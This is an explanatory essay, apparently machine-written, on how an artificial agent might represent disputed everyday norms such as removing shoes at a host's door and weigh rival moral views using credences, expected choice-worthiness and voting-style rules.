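# How an artificial agent should represent and act on disputed norms of everyday conduct

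## What is an everyday norm, and in what ways can an agent be unsure of one?

An everyday norm is a rule about ordinary conduct, such as how to greet someone, what to wear to dinner or whether to talk in a library. Groups have different rules and seldom write them down. An artificial agent (software or a robot that acts or gives advice on someone's behalf) therefore has to deal with these rules without being certain which ones apply.

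A guest standing at a friend's door might ask the assistant on their phone whether to take off their shoes. The stakes are low, since a wrong answer means some embarrassment for the guest or a dirty carpet for the host, but the right answer is hard to look up. In February 2022 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about this. As guests, 55% said they would do whatever the host preferred, and the rest split evenly between shoes off and shoes on. As hosts, 59% said guests should do whatever they found most comfortable, while 24% preferred shoes off and 17% preferred shoes on. If guests and hosts met at random, roughly a third of visits (0.55 × 0.59 ≈ 0.32) would pair a guest who defers to the host with a host who defers to the guest, and the rule "do as your host prefers" would not tell the guest what to do.

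### Context, action and status

A norm is a group's rule that an action is required, forbidden or permitted in a given context. The group can be as small as one household or as large as a country. In a household's no-shoes rule, the context is a visit indoors, the action is keeping one's shoes on, and the status is forbidden.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define context to include the room, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role. A dinner guest and a plumber in the same house may face different rules. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, note that people may hit each other in a boxing match but not in daily life.

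"Permitted" can mean either "optional" or just "not forbidden". Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a program that learns norms from English sentences, for which they had to decide what "can" and "may" mean. Their example is eating on a bus, but the same ambiguity arises with shoes at the door. A host who tells a guest "you can keep your shoes on" means that it is optional. A guest who asks "can I keep my shoes on?" only wants to hear that it is not forbidden, so even a host who required shoes would answer yes. The narrower sense, "optional", is more useful for an agent, because required, optional and forbidden then exclude one another and the agent can divide its confidence among the three.

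### What people do and what they think one should do

Malle and colleagues count an instruction as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too. The demand separates norms, such as queuing for coffee, from shared tastes, such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do but nobody insists on.

Olson and Forbus's program stores a norm's status separately from how often people engage in the behavior, which it records on a scale from "never" to "continuously". They point out that cheating is common, yet most people still condemn it. An agent that gives advice needs this separation, since otherwise it would have to drop a rule whenever enough people broke it.

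Conduct can also mislead an observer about which norms people hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a study of the Ik, a people whose starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch under their norm of sharing. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have wrongly concluded that the Ik had no such norm.

An agent can mistake a household's habit for a rule that applies to guests. CBS News' *Most Americans are "shoes off" at home* reports on a May 2023 poll which found that nearly two in three Americans take their shoes off in their own homes, but two thirds of those people do not ask guests to do the same. An assistant that saw a family in socks and inferred a rule for visitors would usually be wrong. Asking whether something is "normal" may not help much, because, as Bear and Knobe argue in *Normality*, people's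 idea of the normal is part descriptive and part prescriptive.

Norms also involve what people think others think. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it and to believe that one ought to. Those expectations can be false. The same encyclopedia entry describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. An agent can therefore infer different norms from the same town depending on whether it asks residents what people there expect or what they themselves think is right.

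### Four doubts at the door

The assistant may not know which rule this household has, but it could find out by messaging the host. Otherwise, knowing something about the host, such as their age, would help it guess. In the CBS News poll, nearly half of adults under thirty said they would ask guests to take off their shoes, while very few of those aged 45 and over did.

The assistant may also know the rule but be unsure whether it covers the present situation. Guests in this household take off their shoes, but the party may be moving between the kitchen and the garden, or a guest may be wearing an ankle brace or only stepping into the hall to hand over a parcel. Sometimes the host has never considered such a case, so there is no answer to find until the host decides.

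The rule may also conflict with another. In an article from AARP, an American organisation for older people, the etiquette trainer Diane Gottsman advises hosts to tell guests about a shoes-off rule in advance, so that nobody gets caught with tattered socks. Suppose this host forgot, and the guest's socks have holes. The shoes-off rule now conflicts with the rule against embarrassing people, and the assistant could know both rules perfectly and still not know which should give way.

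Finally, the rule may not deserve to be followed. Many well-established norms are harmful, and the encyclopedia entry on social norms cites as examples those that discriminate against women and minorities. In a household where the hired help must go barefoot while everyone else keeps their shoes on, the assistant might be sure that the rule exists and applies, but unsure whether to help enforce it.

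Which rule the household holds, and whether it covers tonight's party, are questions of fact about what certain people believe and want. Doubt about them is norm uncertainty. Whether the rule deserves obedience stays open after all those facts are in, and doubt about that is moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant facts. (How far etiquette raises moral questions at all depends on the moral/conventional distinction, the proposed difference between wrongs that no authority can make acceptable and breaches of rules that an authority could change.)

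An agent weighing one rule against another can face two kinds of uncertainty. It may be unsure how strongly the people in the house care about clean floors and about a guest's dignity, which is a matter of fact, or how strongly they ought to care, which is not. This distinction is useful in practice because more evidence about the host reduces the first kind, norm uncertainty, but may not reduce the second.

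### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences in mutually exclusive answers that cover every possibility add up to 1. The assistant can take its starting credences from the YouGov figures: 0.24 that the host wants shoes off, 0.59 that the host leaves it to the guest, and 0.17 that the host wants shoes on. Suppose the guest then sees a row of shoes inside the door, and that, to use invented figures, such a row appears in 90% of shoes-off homes, 40% of homes where the guest may choose, and 10% of shoes-on homes. Multiplying each starting credence by the matching percentage gives 0.216, 0.236 and 0.017. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.469, gives new credences of 0.46 for shoes off, 0.50 for the guest's choice and 0.04 for shoes on. The row of shoes nearly doubles the credence in a shoes-off rule,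 but the guest's choice is still slightly more likely.

A credence is an agent's own degree of belief, and it may not match the agent's evidence. An assistant that overlooked a message from the host might keep a credence of 0.46 when its evidence warranted 0.99. An agent can also have credences in moral claims, such as the claim that nobody has any reason to go along with the barefoot rule for the help, but it can't get its starting credence in those claims from a poll.

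### Unknown rules and disputed rules

A norm is unknown to an agent that has no evidence about it, and disputed when the agent has good evidence that people disagree. Olson and Forbus give an example of a disputed norm in which a bus driver tells the agent that it may eat on the bus, two friends say that it should not, a stranger says that it should, and a sign says that it can. These five statements give the agent plenty of evidence, but they conflict. If the agent had never heard anyone mention food on buses, the norm would be unknown to it.

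An agent that knows nothing about a norm and an agent that has heard a hundred conflicting answers might both report a credence of one third in each of required, optional and forbidden. Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence, can distinguish the two states because it replaces the single number with an interval. The distinction matters because the first agent should ask somebody, while the second would learn little from one more answer and must decide whose answer to act on. Expert opinion will not always settle that, since National Geographic found etiquette experts as divided about shoes as the American public.

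A norm can also be disputed at one level and settled at another. Americans disagree about wearing shoes indoors, but a particular host may have a clear rule. National statistics only help the assistant guess that rule, and it should drop them as soon as the host states it. If the two people who live there disagree, asking one of them will not settle the matter.

### What human psychology asks of an agent

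Malle and colleagues use the way people mentally represent norms to work out what an artificial agent would need. The agent would have to recognise its context and recall the norms that apply there, register how strongly people insist on each norm, and learn from several kinds of source, because each kind leaves gaps.

There is fairly good evidence that the norms people recall depend on the setting. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 online participants pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and gave them a minute per scene to type what they were supposed to do, allowed to do or not allowed to do there. For each of eight scenes, the researchers took the ten most common answers of each type. Of the 80 prescriptions, 87.5% appeared for only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the 80 prohibitions.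 The researchers suggest that entering a place brings to mind what one should do there, while people tend to think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden act.

This fits a design that Malle and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Checking every possible action against every norm would overwhelm an agent, so it should plan mainly from the prescriptions that its context activates, and ask for clarification when a goal matches none of them. However, the high figure for prescriptions is partly due to the choice of scenes. The researchers picked public places that were easy to tell apart, such as a cave and a boardroom, whereas the assistant at the door has to distinguish between two private homes that look alike and have opposite rules.

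Norms vary in strength. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ranked expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" in the same order. Malle and colleagues propose to write strength as a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). When norms conflict, the agent compares their strengths and breaks the one whose violation is less serious. They point to an algorithm in which a violation also becomes more serious the longer it lasts, so that keeping one's shoes on through dinner would be worse than keeping them on for a minute in the hall.

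A strength of 0.5 on this scale means that people leave the choice open. It is easily confused with a credence of 0.5 in a rule, which means that the agent cannot tell whether the rule holds. The scale also misrepresents disputed norms. If half a community says that guests must remove their shoes and the other half says that they must not, the average is 0.5, or "optional", which nobody in the community believes. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to put a confidence interval around the estimate. A wide interval would show the agent that something was wrong, but not that opinion had split into two camps.

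As for learning, they describe four sources of evidence:

- Explicit instruction, on signs or in speech, is the most direct source, but people rarely spell out their norms.
- Other people's behaviour shows what is common. It shows little about prohibitions, since someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible, and it does not separate norms from tastes.
- The consequences of behaviour help with that last problem. At a beach people both eat ice cream and queue for it, and only the queueing costs them something they would rather not pay, which suggests a norm. Unlacing wet boots on a cold doorstep is evidence of the same sort.
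- Approval and disapproval reveal strength as well as status, but people seldom praise ordinary compliance, and disapproval comes only after somebody has broken the rule.

Malle and colleagues think an agent should store the norms it learns from these sources. An agent that only copied what earns no complaint could learn to behave acceptably, but it could not say what it had learned, and it could not notice that two norms conflict because it would have no norms to compare. The second failing is worse for the assistant, which needs to see that two rules apply when a guest has holes in their socks. Malle and colleagues recommend giving an agent a starting set of norms suited to its role and community, which it then revises by watching, being corrected and asking.

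## Does a rule of etiquette have moral authority?

An assistant can be certain that a household has a shoes-off rule, and that it covers tonight's party, without knowing how bad it would be for a guest to break it. If etiquette is only custom, the remaining doubts are about what the host expects, which a message will settle. But if people use manners to show respect, a guest who walks in wearing muddy boots may wrong the host as well as annoy them. The assistant is then also uncertain how much the slight matters morally.

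### Foot's comparison with morality

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives from categorical ones. "You should warm the jug" is hypothetical because it applies only to someone who wants hot coffee. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person wants, and Kant held that moral requirements are of this kind. The British philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that rules of etiquette, like the rules of a club, are also categorical in form. If a guest announces that he has no interest in being polite, people will still say that he should take off his shoes.

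A Kantian can reply that the guest may ask why he should bother with etiquette, whereas moral considerations give everybody a reason to act. Foot did not think philosophers were entitled to assume this. She concluded that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical than statements about etiquette, and she attributed morality's stronger hold on people to the way they learn it, as Hauptli (2013) explains in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*. She was questioning morality's special status, not trying to raise the status of etiquette. She later changed her mind about the comparison, according to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021).

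Her observation about wording still holds. An agent that stores norms as "required" or "forbidden" cannot tell from those labels whether a norm gives a reason to someone who does not care about it. If moral rules do have more authority than rules of etiquette, the difference must come from something other than their wording.

### Manners as a display of respect

Etiquette might get moral authority from the worth, or dignity, that people have regardless of what they have done. Kantians think moral rules protect this worth, and in *Appearing Respectful* (1999), the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manners do too. We acknowledge people's worth indirectly when we let their interests limit what we do, for instance by not taking their property. We acknowledge it directly by treating them politely. Buss thinks there is no other direct way, because even saying "you are worthy of respect" whenever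 a neighbour passed the salt would just be an unusual way of saying thank you.

Buss's main argument is a thought experiment about a community whose members never obstruct one another's aims and have no fear that anyone will. One member examines her fingernails whenever you try to talk to her. Buss thinks she fails to treat you with respect, even though she leaves you free to do as you like. The example is persuasive about open contempt, but many breaches of etiquette involve none. A guest who keeps his shoes on because nobody mentioned the rule shows only that he didn't know it. Buss partly allows for this. She does not defend every rule about where to put the fork, and she thinks a mistake in manners should trouble someone's conscience if they made it because they did not care about appearing respectful.

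Manners differ between cultures far more than most moral rules do. Buss's explanation is that a group can turn almost any act into a sign of respect, so the differences need not mean that manners are mere custom. In an example she takes from Hume, a Spaniard leaves his house before his guest to show that the guest is now its master, while hosts in other countries leave last out of deference. Each could offend the other's guests. Buss concludes that good manners sometimes require people to break their own code, because what counts is how the other person will interpret the act. A list of polite acts would therefore not be enough for an agent that deals with people from several cultures.

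Buss holds that the duty not to be rude is no more optional than the duty to keep a promise. Other duties outweigh it more often, and one may have to be rude to save a life. But she expects that there are also many occasions when one should break a promise, or trespass on someone's property, to avoid hurting a person's feelings. An agent that always ranked manners below the rest of morality would get those cases wrong.

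Calhoun (2000) notes in *The Virtue of Civility* that moral philosophers rarely list civility among the virtues, although daily life would be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous without it. She defines civility as the display of respect, tolerance or considerateness. People need shared norms to be civil because a display works only if others can understand it. An agent that invented its own way of showing respect would probably fail to communicate it. But Calhoun acknowledges that social consensus also determines which views and behaviour are owed no civil response, and that this consensus may be morally mistaken.

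Early Confucians gave manners a larger place than either of these accounts does. Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, explains that they centred their accounts of virtue on *li*, usually translated as "ritual", which covers funerals and conduct at court as well as dining, greetings and receiving gifts. She separates etiquette, the local rules, from manners, the widely shared values behind them, and says that *li* includes both. She also draws on the Confucians to warn that anyone who decides alone that a shared practice is wrong should be very cautious, because the practice reflects the experience of generations. Stohr (2018), in *The Etiquette of Eating*, uses Confucian and Kantian ideas to argue that dinner-party conventions matter morally because they help people pursue moral aims together.

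If these philosophers are right, the assistant's doubt about the guest's shoes has three parts. After the guest saw the row of shoes, the assistant reached a credence of 0.46 that the host has a shoes-off rule. Suppose it also has a credence of 0.3 that a host with such a rule would see a breach as a slight, and a credence of 0.9 that slighting a host is morally wrong (both figures are invented). Its credence that the guest would wrong the host by keeping his shoes on is then 0.46 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.12. A message from the host could move the first two credences close to 0 or 1, but would not change the third. An assistant that was sure etiquette is only custom would set the third to 0 and worry only about annoying the host.

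### Class and exclusion

Many people distrust etiquette because others have used it to sort them by class. Lord Chesterfield's letters to his son, published in 1774, advised him on rising into "good company", and Samuel Johnson complained that they taught "the morals of a whore, and the manners of a dancing-master". Olberding describes how newly prosperous families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries studied the manners of their "betters" to join them, and how etiquette manuals came to focus on intricate formal rules instead of character. Rousseau also objected that politeness made everybody behave alike and hid who they really were.

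Olberding replies that people who praise rustic simplicity tend to be privileged enough to romanticise it. That may be true of Rousseau's admirers, but it does not help a dinner guest who has been made to feel small for using the wrong fork. Buss has a better answer for that guest. Because manners vary between groups, insiders can use an acceptable rule to remind someone that they are an outsider, for example by making a point of treating a shy stranger very formally. She holds that this is rude even though it follows the rule, much as sarcastic praise is an insult.

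Some codes of manners are degrading in themselves. Buss describes one under which Untouchables in India could not say "I" to a Brahmin and had to call themselves something like "your humble dog". If the point of manners is to acknowledge everyone's worth, this code was ill-mannered as well as unjust. Buss does not object to rank as such, since students can defer to teachers without anyone denying the students' worth. She reports that reasonable people disagree about a code under which only men hold doors for women. Some think it expresses a low opinion of women, while others think it is respectful but rests on a false view of how the sexes differ. The assistant would have to make a similar judgment about the household where only the hired help go barefoot, because the unequal treatment alone does not show whether the rule marks them as lesser people.

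First Things' *The World's Oldest Virtue* argues instead that etiquette in America is now more elaborate among the young and the poor than among the rich, citing the dress codes and greetings of street gangs. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks etiquette belongs to the upper class, but it does little to answer the complaint about outsiders, because a gang's dress code can exclude them as effectively as a dinner jacket requirement. Buss's answer is stronger, but it also limits what her own side can claim. If a code can fail as manners, an agent cannot infer that a rule deserves respect just because a group calls it polite.

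### Turiel's questions

An agent needs to know what authority people think etiquette has, as well as what authority it really has, because people's beliefs affect how they react to a breach. Psychologists have studied these beliefs since the 1970s, when Elliot Turiel challenged the view of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg that young children see all rules alike, as things that adults impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his method. An experimenter describes a misdeed to a child, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. Further questions test what kind of wrong the child takes it to be. For example, the experimenter might ask whether the act would be right if the teacher said the school had no rule about it, to find out whether the child thinks its wrongness depends on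 authority.

| Question | Typical answer for a moral wrong | Typical answer for a breach of convention |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is it? | More serious | Less serious |
| Would it be acceptable if an authority allowed it? | No | Yes |
| Would it be wrong in other places and at other times? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Why is it wrong? | It harms someone, is unjust or violates rights | It goes against custom, expectations or orders |

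By age four, and often earlier, most children gave systematically different answers about the two kinds of misdeed. Researchers found the same pattern among adults and across a range of nationalities and religions, and have also given the test to a machine. The results refuted the claim that small children treat all rules alike.

By Turiel's account, most etiquette should be conventional rather than moral, and a standard example was calling a teacher by her first name. Yet *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly moral answers about that act. The paper also describes the philosopher Shaun Nichols's work on disgusting breaches of etiquette. American children judged these to be serious, wrong even if an authority allowed them, and wrong everywhere. American college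 students also judged them serious and wrong regardless of authority, but not wrong everywhere, although the three judgments were supposed to occur together.

Nichols proposes that people treat a rule as moral when breaches of it upset them. Royzman et al. (2011) dispute this, citing their earlier finding that beliefs about harm, broadly understood, best predicted who would treat spitting at a dinner table as a moral wrong. A similar dispute arose over culture. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, considered it a moral wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel's side replied that the Indian participants did see harm in it, because they believed that fish would arouse the widow, who might then have sex and offend her husband's spirit. An agent that classified rules by the harm its designers could see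 would misclassify this one.

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told participants stories, such as one about a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it, and asked them directly whether anyone was hurt. People in the poorer Brazilian city of Recife were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs, and in every city people of lower socioeconomic status did so more than people of higher status.

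All of this concerns acts that seem harmless to outsiders. Kelly and colleagues tested the other half of Turiel's account, that people treat harmful acts as wrong whatever an authority says. They suspected that earlier studies had supported it only because those studies used schoolyard harms. In an online study, 1,635 adults each read two versions of a story and said whether the act in each was OK. The versions differed in whether the act was permitted or prohibited, or in when or where it took place. When spanking a disruptive pupil was legal and the principal allowed it, 44% accepted it, compared with 5% when it was prohibited. For physical abuse in commando training, the figures were 58% and 9%. Many participants also accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004.

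These numbers are limited evidence. The participants were volunteers, most of them American, and the order in which they read the stories affected their answers in most of the sets. Permission also made less difference to some acts than to others. Even when nobody had prohibited hair-pulling, only 14% accepted it. A defender of Turiel could also argue that those who accepted spanking when it was legal never regarded it as a moral wrong. But the defender would then be conceding the point in dispute, that an act can cause obvious harm without drawing the moral pattern of answers.

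Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the 2007 paper, and its defenders replied in *On the Morality of Harm* (Stich, Fessler and Kelly). A 2015 study again found that harmful acts outside the schoolyard did not fit the pattern, and again drew criticism of its methods. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, surveys work that has led many researchers to doubt that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Stich co-wrote, calls it "very much an open question" whether Turiel's criteria pick out moral judgments.

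An agent can use Turiel's questions without first settling whether etiquette has moral authority. It should record separately how serious people think a breach is, who could permit it and how widely the rule applies, since these can vary independently. Asking who could permit a breach is especially useful for rules such as taking off shoes at the door. A host can waive that rule, but can't make it kind to mock the holes in a guest's socks by inviting everyone to do so. However, the agent learns only how people regard a rule, and they may be mistaken.

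### Rules with no direct benefit

People often enforce rules that could be broken without harming anyone. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) offer an explanation that does not depend on respect. They call a rule "important" if compliance gives someone else a direct material benefit, as with speed limits, and "silly" if it does not, as with dress codes. A shoes-off rule is therefore important where it saves the host from cleaning the carpet. The word "silly" is deliberately provocative, and they stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to those who follow them.

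One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a people of Brazil. Awá men keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching them might sensibly leave out whatever did not help an arrow fly, but it would then be breaking rules. The one man who made extra-long arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village.

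Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to show why a group might benefit from such rules. In each interaction, two members of a group meet, and an outsider has the chance to break a rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander, who either always punishes breaches or never does. Punishers signal that they are punishers, which slightly reduces their payoff, and the outsider complies only when the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. If a share *p* of members are punishers, a victim can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from an important interaction, before subtracting any loss from signalling, so membership is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. Members do not know *p* but estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and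 they can leave the group permanently.

Silly rules let members see whether bystanders punish without risking a loss. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, a member gets ten observations for each important interaction instead of one. But more interactions also mean more signalling. If each signal reduces the payoff by 0.02, ten signals reduce it by 0.2, which is all a victim can expect to gain from an important interaction when *p* is 0.6.

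The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When 60% were punishers and members were already confident of this, silly rules only reduced members' payoffs, and at a signalling cost of 0.02 the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. The researchers then made members less confident. A confident member starts as if they had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so meeting one more non-punisher lowers their estimate of *p*, the share of punishers, from 0.60 to 0.59 (30/51). A less confident member also starts at 0.60, but with the weight of only two observations (1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers), so the same encounter lowers their estimate to 0.40 (1.2/3), and membership no longer looks worthwhile. At a low signalling cost, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with about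 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules that survived did so only after losing most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

This result depends on the assumption that anyone who enforces silly rules also enforces important ones. If the people who frown at a guest's brown shoes would ignore the theft of his coat, he cannot judge from their frowns whether his coat is safe. The simulated members also know every rule from the start, so the model is little help in explaining how an agent could learn them. It does provide a reason why a group might be worse off without its dress code even if no individual breach matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of artificial agents that ignored silly rules would make it harder for people to tell how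 well their group enforces the rest, but they do not answer the question.

They also conclude that an agent should expect silly rules to vary between groups for any reason or none, and important rules to vary only when there is a cause. When following every rule would be very burdensome, they say, the agent should give up the silly ones first. This advice conflicts with Buss's view, because a rule whose only benefit is sparing people from insult counts as silly under a definition limited to material benefits. An agent that accepted both accounts would have to check what breaking a rule would express before giving it up.

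Later work studied agents that learn rather than follow fixed strategies. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and found that silly rules helped the programs learn to enforce and comply with rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could pick up arbitrary rules from a group. Two models discussed exam questions under a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and answered a newcomer with "No response" unless it followed the rule too. Newcomers that had only a record of earlier discussions largely failed to learn the rules, even when they ran on a frontier model. They did better with an added component that edited their answers to fit the group's norms, though results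 varied widely by rule type and model.

The researchers then gave individual members of the group harmless quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks. Children copy pointless actions too, but they do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether the models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues capped answers at 200 words and introduced quirks that used up space, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers kept copying. With the strongest model, both accuracy and compliance with the real rule fell by more than half. An assistant with this weakness would mistake a household's habits for its rules. It could at least ask the host, whereas the newcomers in the experiment could only watch, take part and notice when nobody answered.

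## How can credences in rival moral views be turned into a choice?

An assistant can know all the facts about a house rule and still be unsure how much the rule ought to count. Suppose a household's shoes-off rule applies to tonight's dinner, and a guest with holes in his socks would rather keep his shoes on. He can take them off, ask the host for an exception, or keep them on without asking. The assistant has some credence in each of three moral views. On the first, customs are binding, so the guest owes it to the host to follow the rule, although a polite request for an exception does little harm. On the second, only welfare counts, so his embarrassment weighs against the work of cleaning the carpet. On the third, the guest has the right to decide what he wears on his feet, and asking permission gives up a little of that freedom.

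The table gives invented credences and scores. Each score is the option's choice-worthiness, meaning how strongly the view favours it.

| View | Credence | Shoes off | Ask the host | Shoes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom binds | 0.40 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Only welfare counts | 0.35 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| The guest decides | 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

### Following the likeliest view or the likeliest option

The simplest rule is to act on the view with the highest credence. Here that view is "custom binds", so the guest should take off his shoes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this rule "My Favorite Theory" and object that it depends on how the agent counts views. Suppose the assistant notices that custom might bind because following house rules shows respect, or because customs hold a group together. It splits its 0.40 credence in "custom binds" evenly between these two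 versions, which score the options identically. "Only welfare counts" now has the highest credence, at 0.35, so the advice changes to asking the host, although the assistant has learned nothing relevant to the shoes.

The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two views as one if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which they differ. But most views differ on some choice the agent might face, so a realistic agent is left with a tiny credence in each. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more than benefits to the better off, but does not know how much more. If she divides that credence among 98 versions of the view at 1% each and has 2% credence in utilitarianism, then utilitarianism is her favourite theory, and she must follow it even where all 98 versions forbid what it recommends.

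A second rule, "My Favorite Option", avoids this trouble by choosing the option most likely to be best. Splitting a view in two makes no difference, because the agent adds the credences of the two halves together. Shoes off is best with credence 0.40, asking with 0.35 and shoes on with 0.25, so the guest should again take off his shoes. But shoes off is the worst option on both of the other views, so the assistant would be recommending an option it thinks is 60% likely to be the worst, even though asking is within two points of the best on every view.

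Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.51 in a view on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 0.49 in a view on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. Both rules select A. Most people would choose B, accepting a 0.51 chance of a minor wrong to avoid a 0.49 chance of a grave one.

### Maximising expected choice-worthiness

To take stakes into account, an agent can multiply each view's score for an option by its credence in that view, and add up the results:

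expected choice-worthiness of option *A* = Σ (credence in view *i*) × (choice-worthiness of *A* on view *i*)

This gives 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 5.4 for shoes off, 3.2 + 2.1 + 2.0 = 7.3 for asking the host, and 0 + 1.75 + 2.5 = 4.25 for shoes on. Asking has the highest score, so the assistant should tell the guest to ask.

The formula is the standard one for choosing under factual uncertainty, with moral views in place of states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the two kinds of uncertainty deserve the same treatment. We can assign a probability to a basic moral principle even if it is necessarily true or necessarily false, just as we can to a mathematical claim. For example, someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

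They also describe a woman, Sophie, who is sure that she must not eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. This argument also works well for an assistant, which will often be unable to say whether its doubt about a slight concerns the host's feelings or their moral importance.

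### Comparing strengths between views

The calculation assumed that a point means the same on every view. If the third view's scores are multiplied by 100, to 0, 800 and 1,000, expected choice-worthiness becomes 5.4 for shoes off, 205.3 for asking and 251.75 for shoes on, so the assistant should tell the guest to keep his shoes on. Any multiplier above 7.1 makes shoes on the best option.

Yet the third view is unchanged, because asking still lies four fifths of the way from the worst option to the best. Multiplying all of a view's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the view, just as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. But an agent needs a common unit before it can add scores from different views, and the views themselves may not supply one.

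Even closely related views can lack a common unit. Utilitarians count each extra year of happy life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to years that go to people who have had fewer. MacAskill and colleagues try to match the two by assuming that they agree on the value of saving one more life, but the exchange rate then depends on which patient one starts from. If a drug gives a patient nine more years, and the prioritarian measures value as the square root of years lived, nine utilitarian units equal one prioritarian unit for a patient aged 16 (√25 − √16) but only about half a unit for a patient aged 64 (√73 − √64).

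Some philosophers concluded from problems like this that weighing moral views against each other is hopeless. Edward Gracely called it "ultimately meaningless and fruitless" and recommended following the most likely view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the agent should use whatever information its views provide. They recommend maximizing expected choice-worthiness when the strengths of the views' judgments can be compared, and using rules adapted from voting when they can't.

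**Borda scoring** needs only rankings, so it suits someone who thinks that taking one's shoes off is better than asking, and asking better than keeping them on, but has no idea how much better. On each view, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The agent multiplies these points by its credence in the view, then adds up the results for each option. On "custom binds", shoes off scores 2, asking 0 and shoes on −2. The scores are −2, 2 and 0 on "only welfare counts", and −2, 0 and 2 on "the guest decides". The weighted totals are −0.4, 0.7 and −0.3, so the agent asks.

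Voting theorists often prefer rules that elect any option that would beat every other option head-to-head. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such rules because they can respond perversely when credences change. In one example, a military commander raises her credence in a view from 1/16 to 1/4, and a popular rule of this type switches to an option that the view ranks lower than her previous choice. Under Borda scoring, raising the credence in a view never leads to an option that the view ranks lower.

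The Borda count discards a lot of information. If the assistant drops the welfare view and divides its credence equally between the other two views, all three options have a Borda total of zero. Yet asking scores 8 out of 10 on both views, while each of the other options scores 10 on one view and 0 on the other.

**Variance voting** keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a view. The agent subtracts the view's average score from each score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures the scores' spread. The "custom binds" scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 4.32, so 10 for shoes off, 8 for asking and 0 for shoes on become 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. In the same order, the welfare view's scores become −1.22, 1.22 and 0, and the third view's become −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93. Weighted by credence, the totals are −0.41 for shoes off, 0.73 for asking and −0.32 for shoes on. Multiplying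 a view's scores by 100 multiplies their standard deviation by 100, so the result stays the same.

| Rule | Shoes off | Ask the host | Shoes on | Choice | Choice after multiplying the third view by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | 10 | 8 | 0 | Shoes off | Shoes off |
| Option most likely to be best | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Shoes off | Shoes off |
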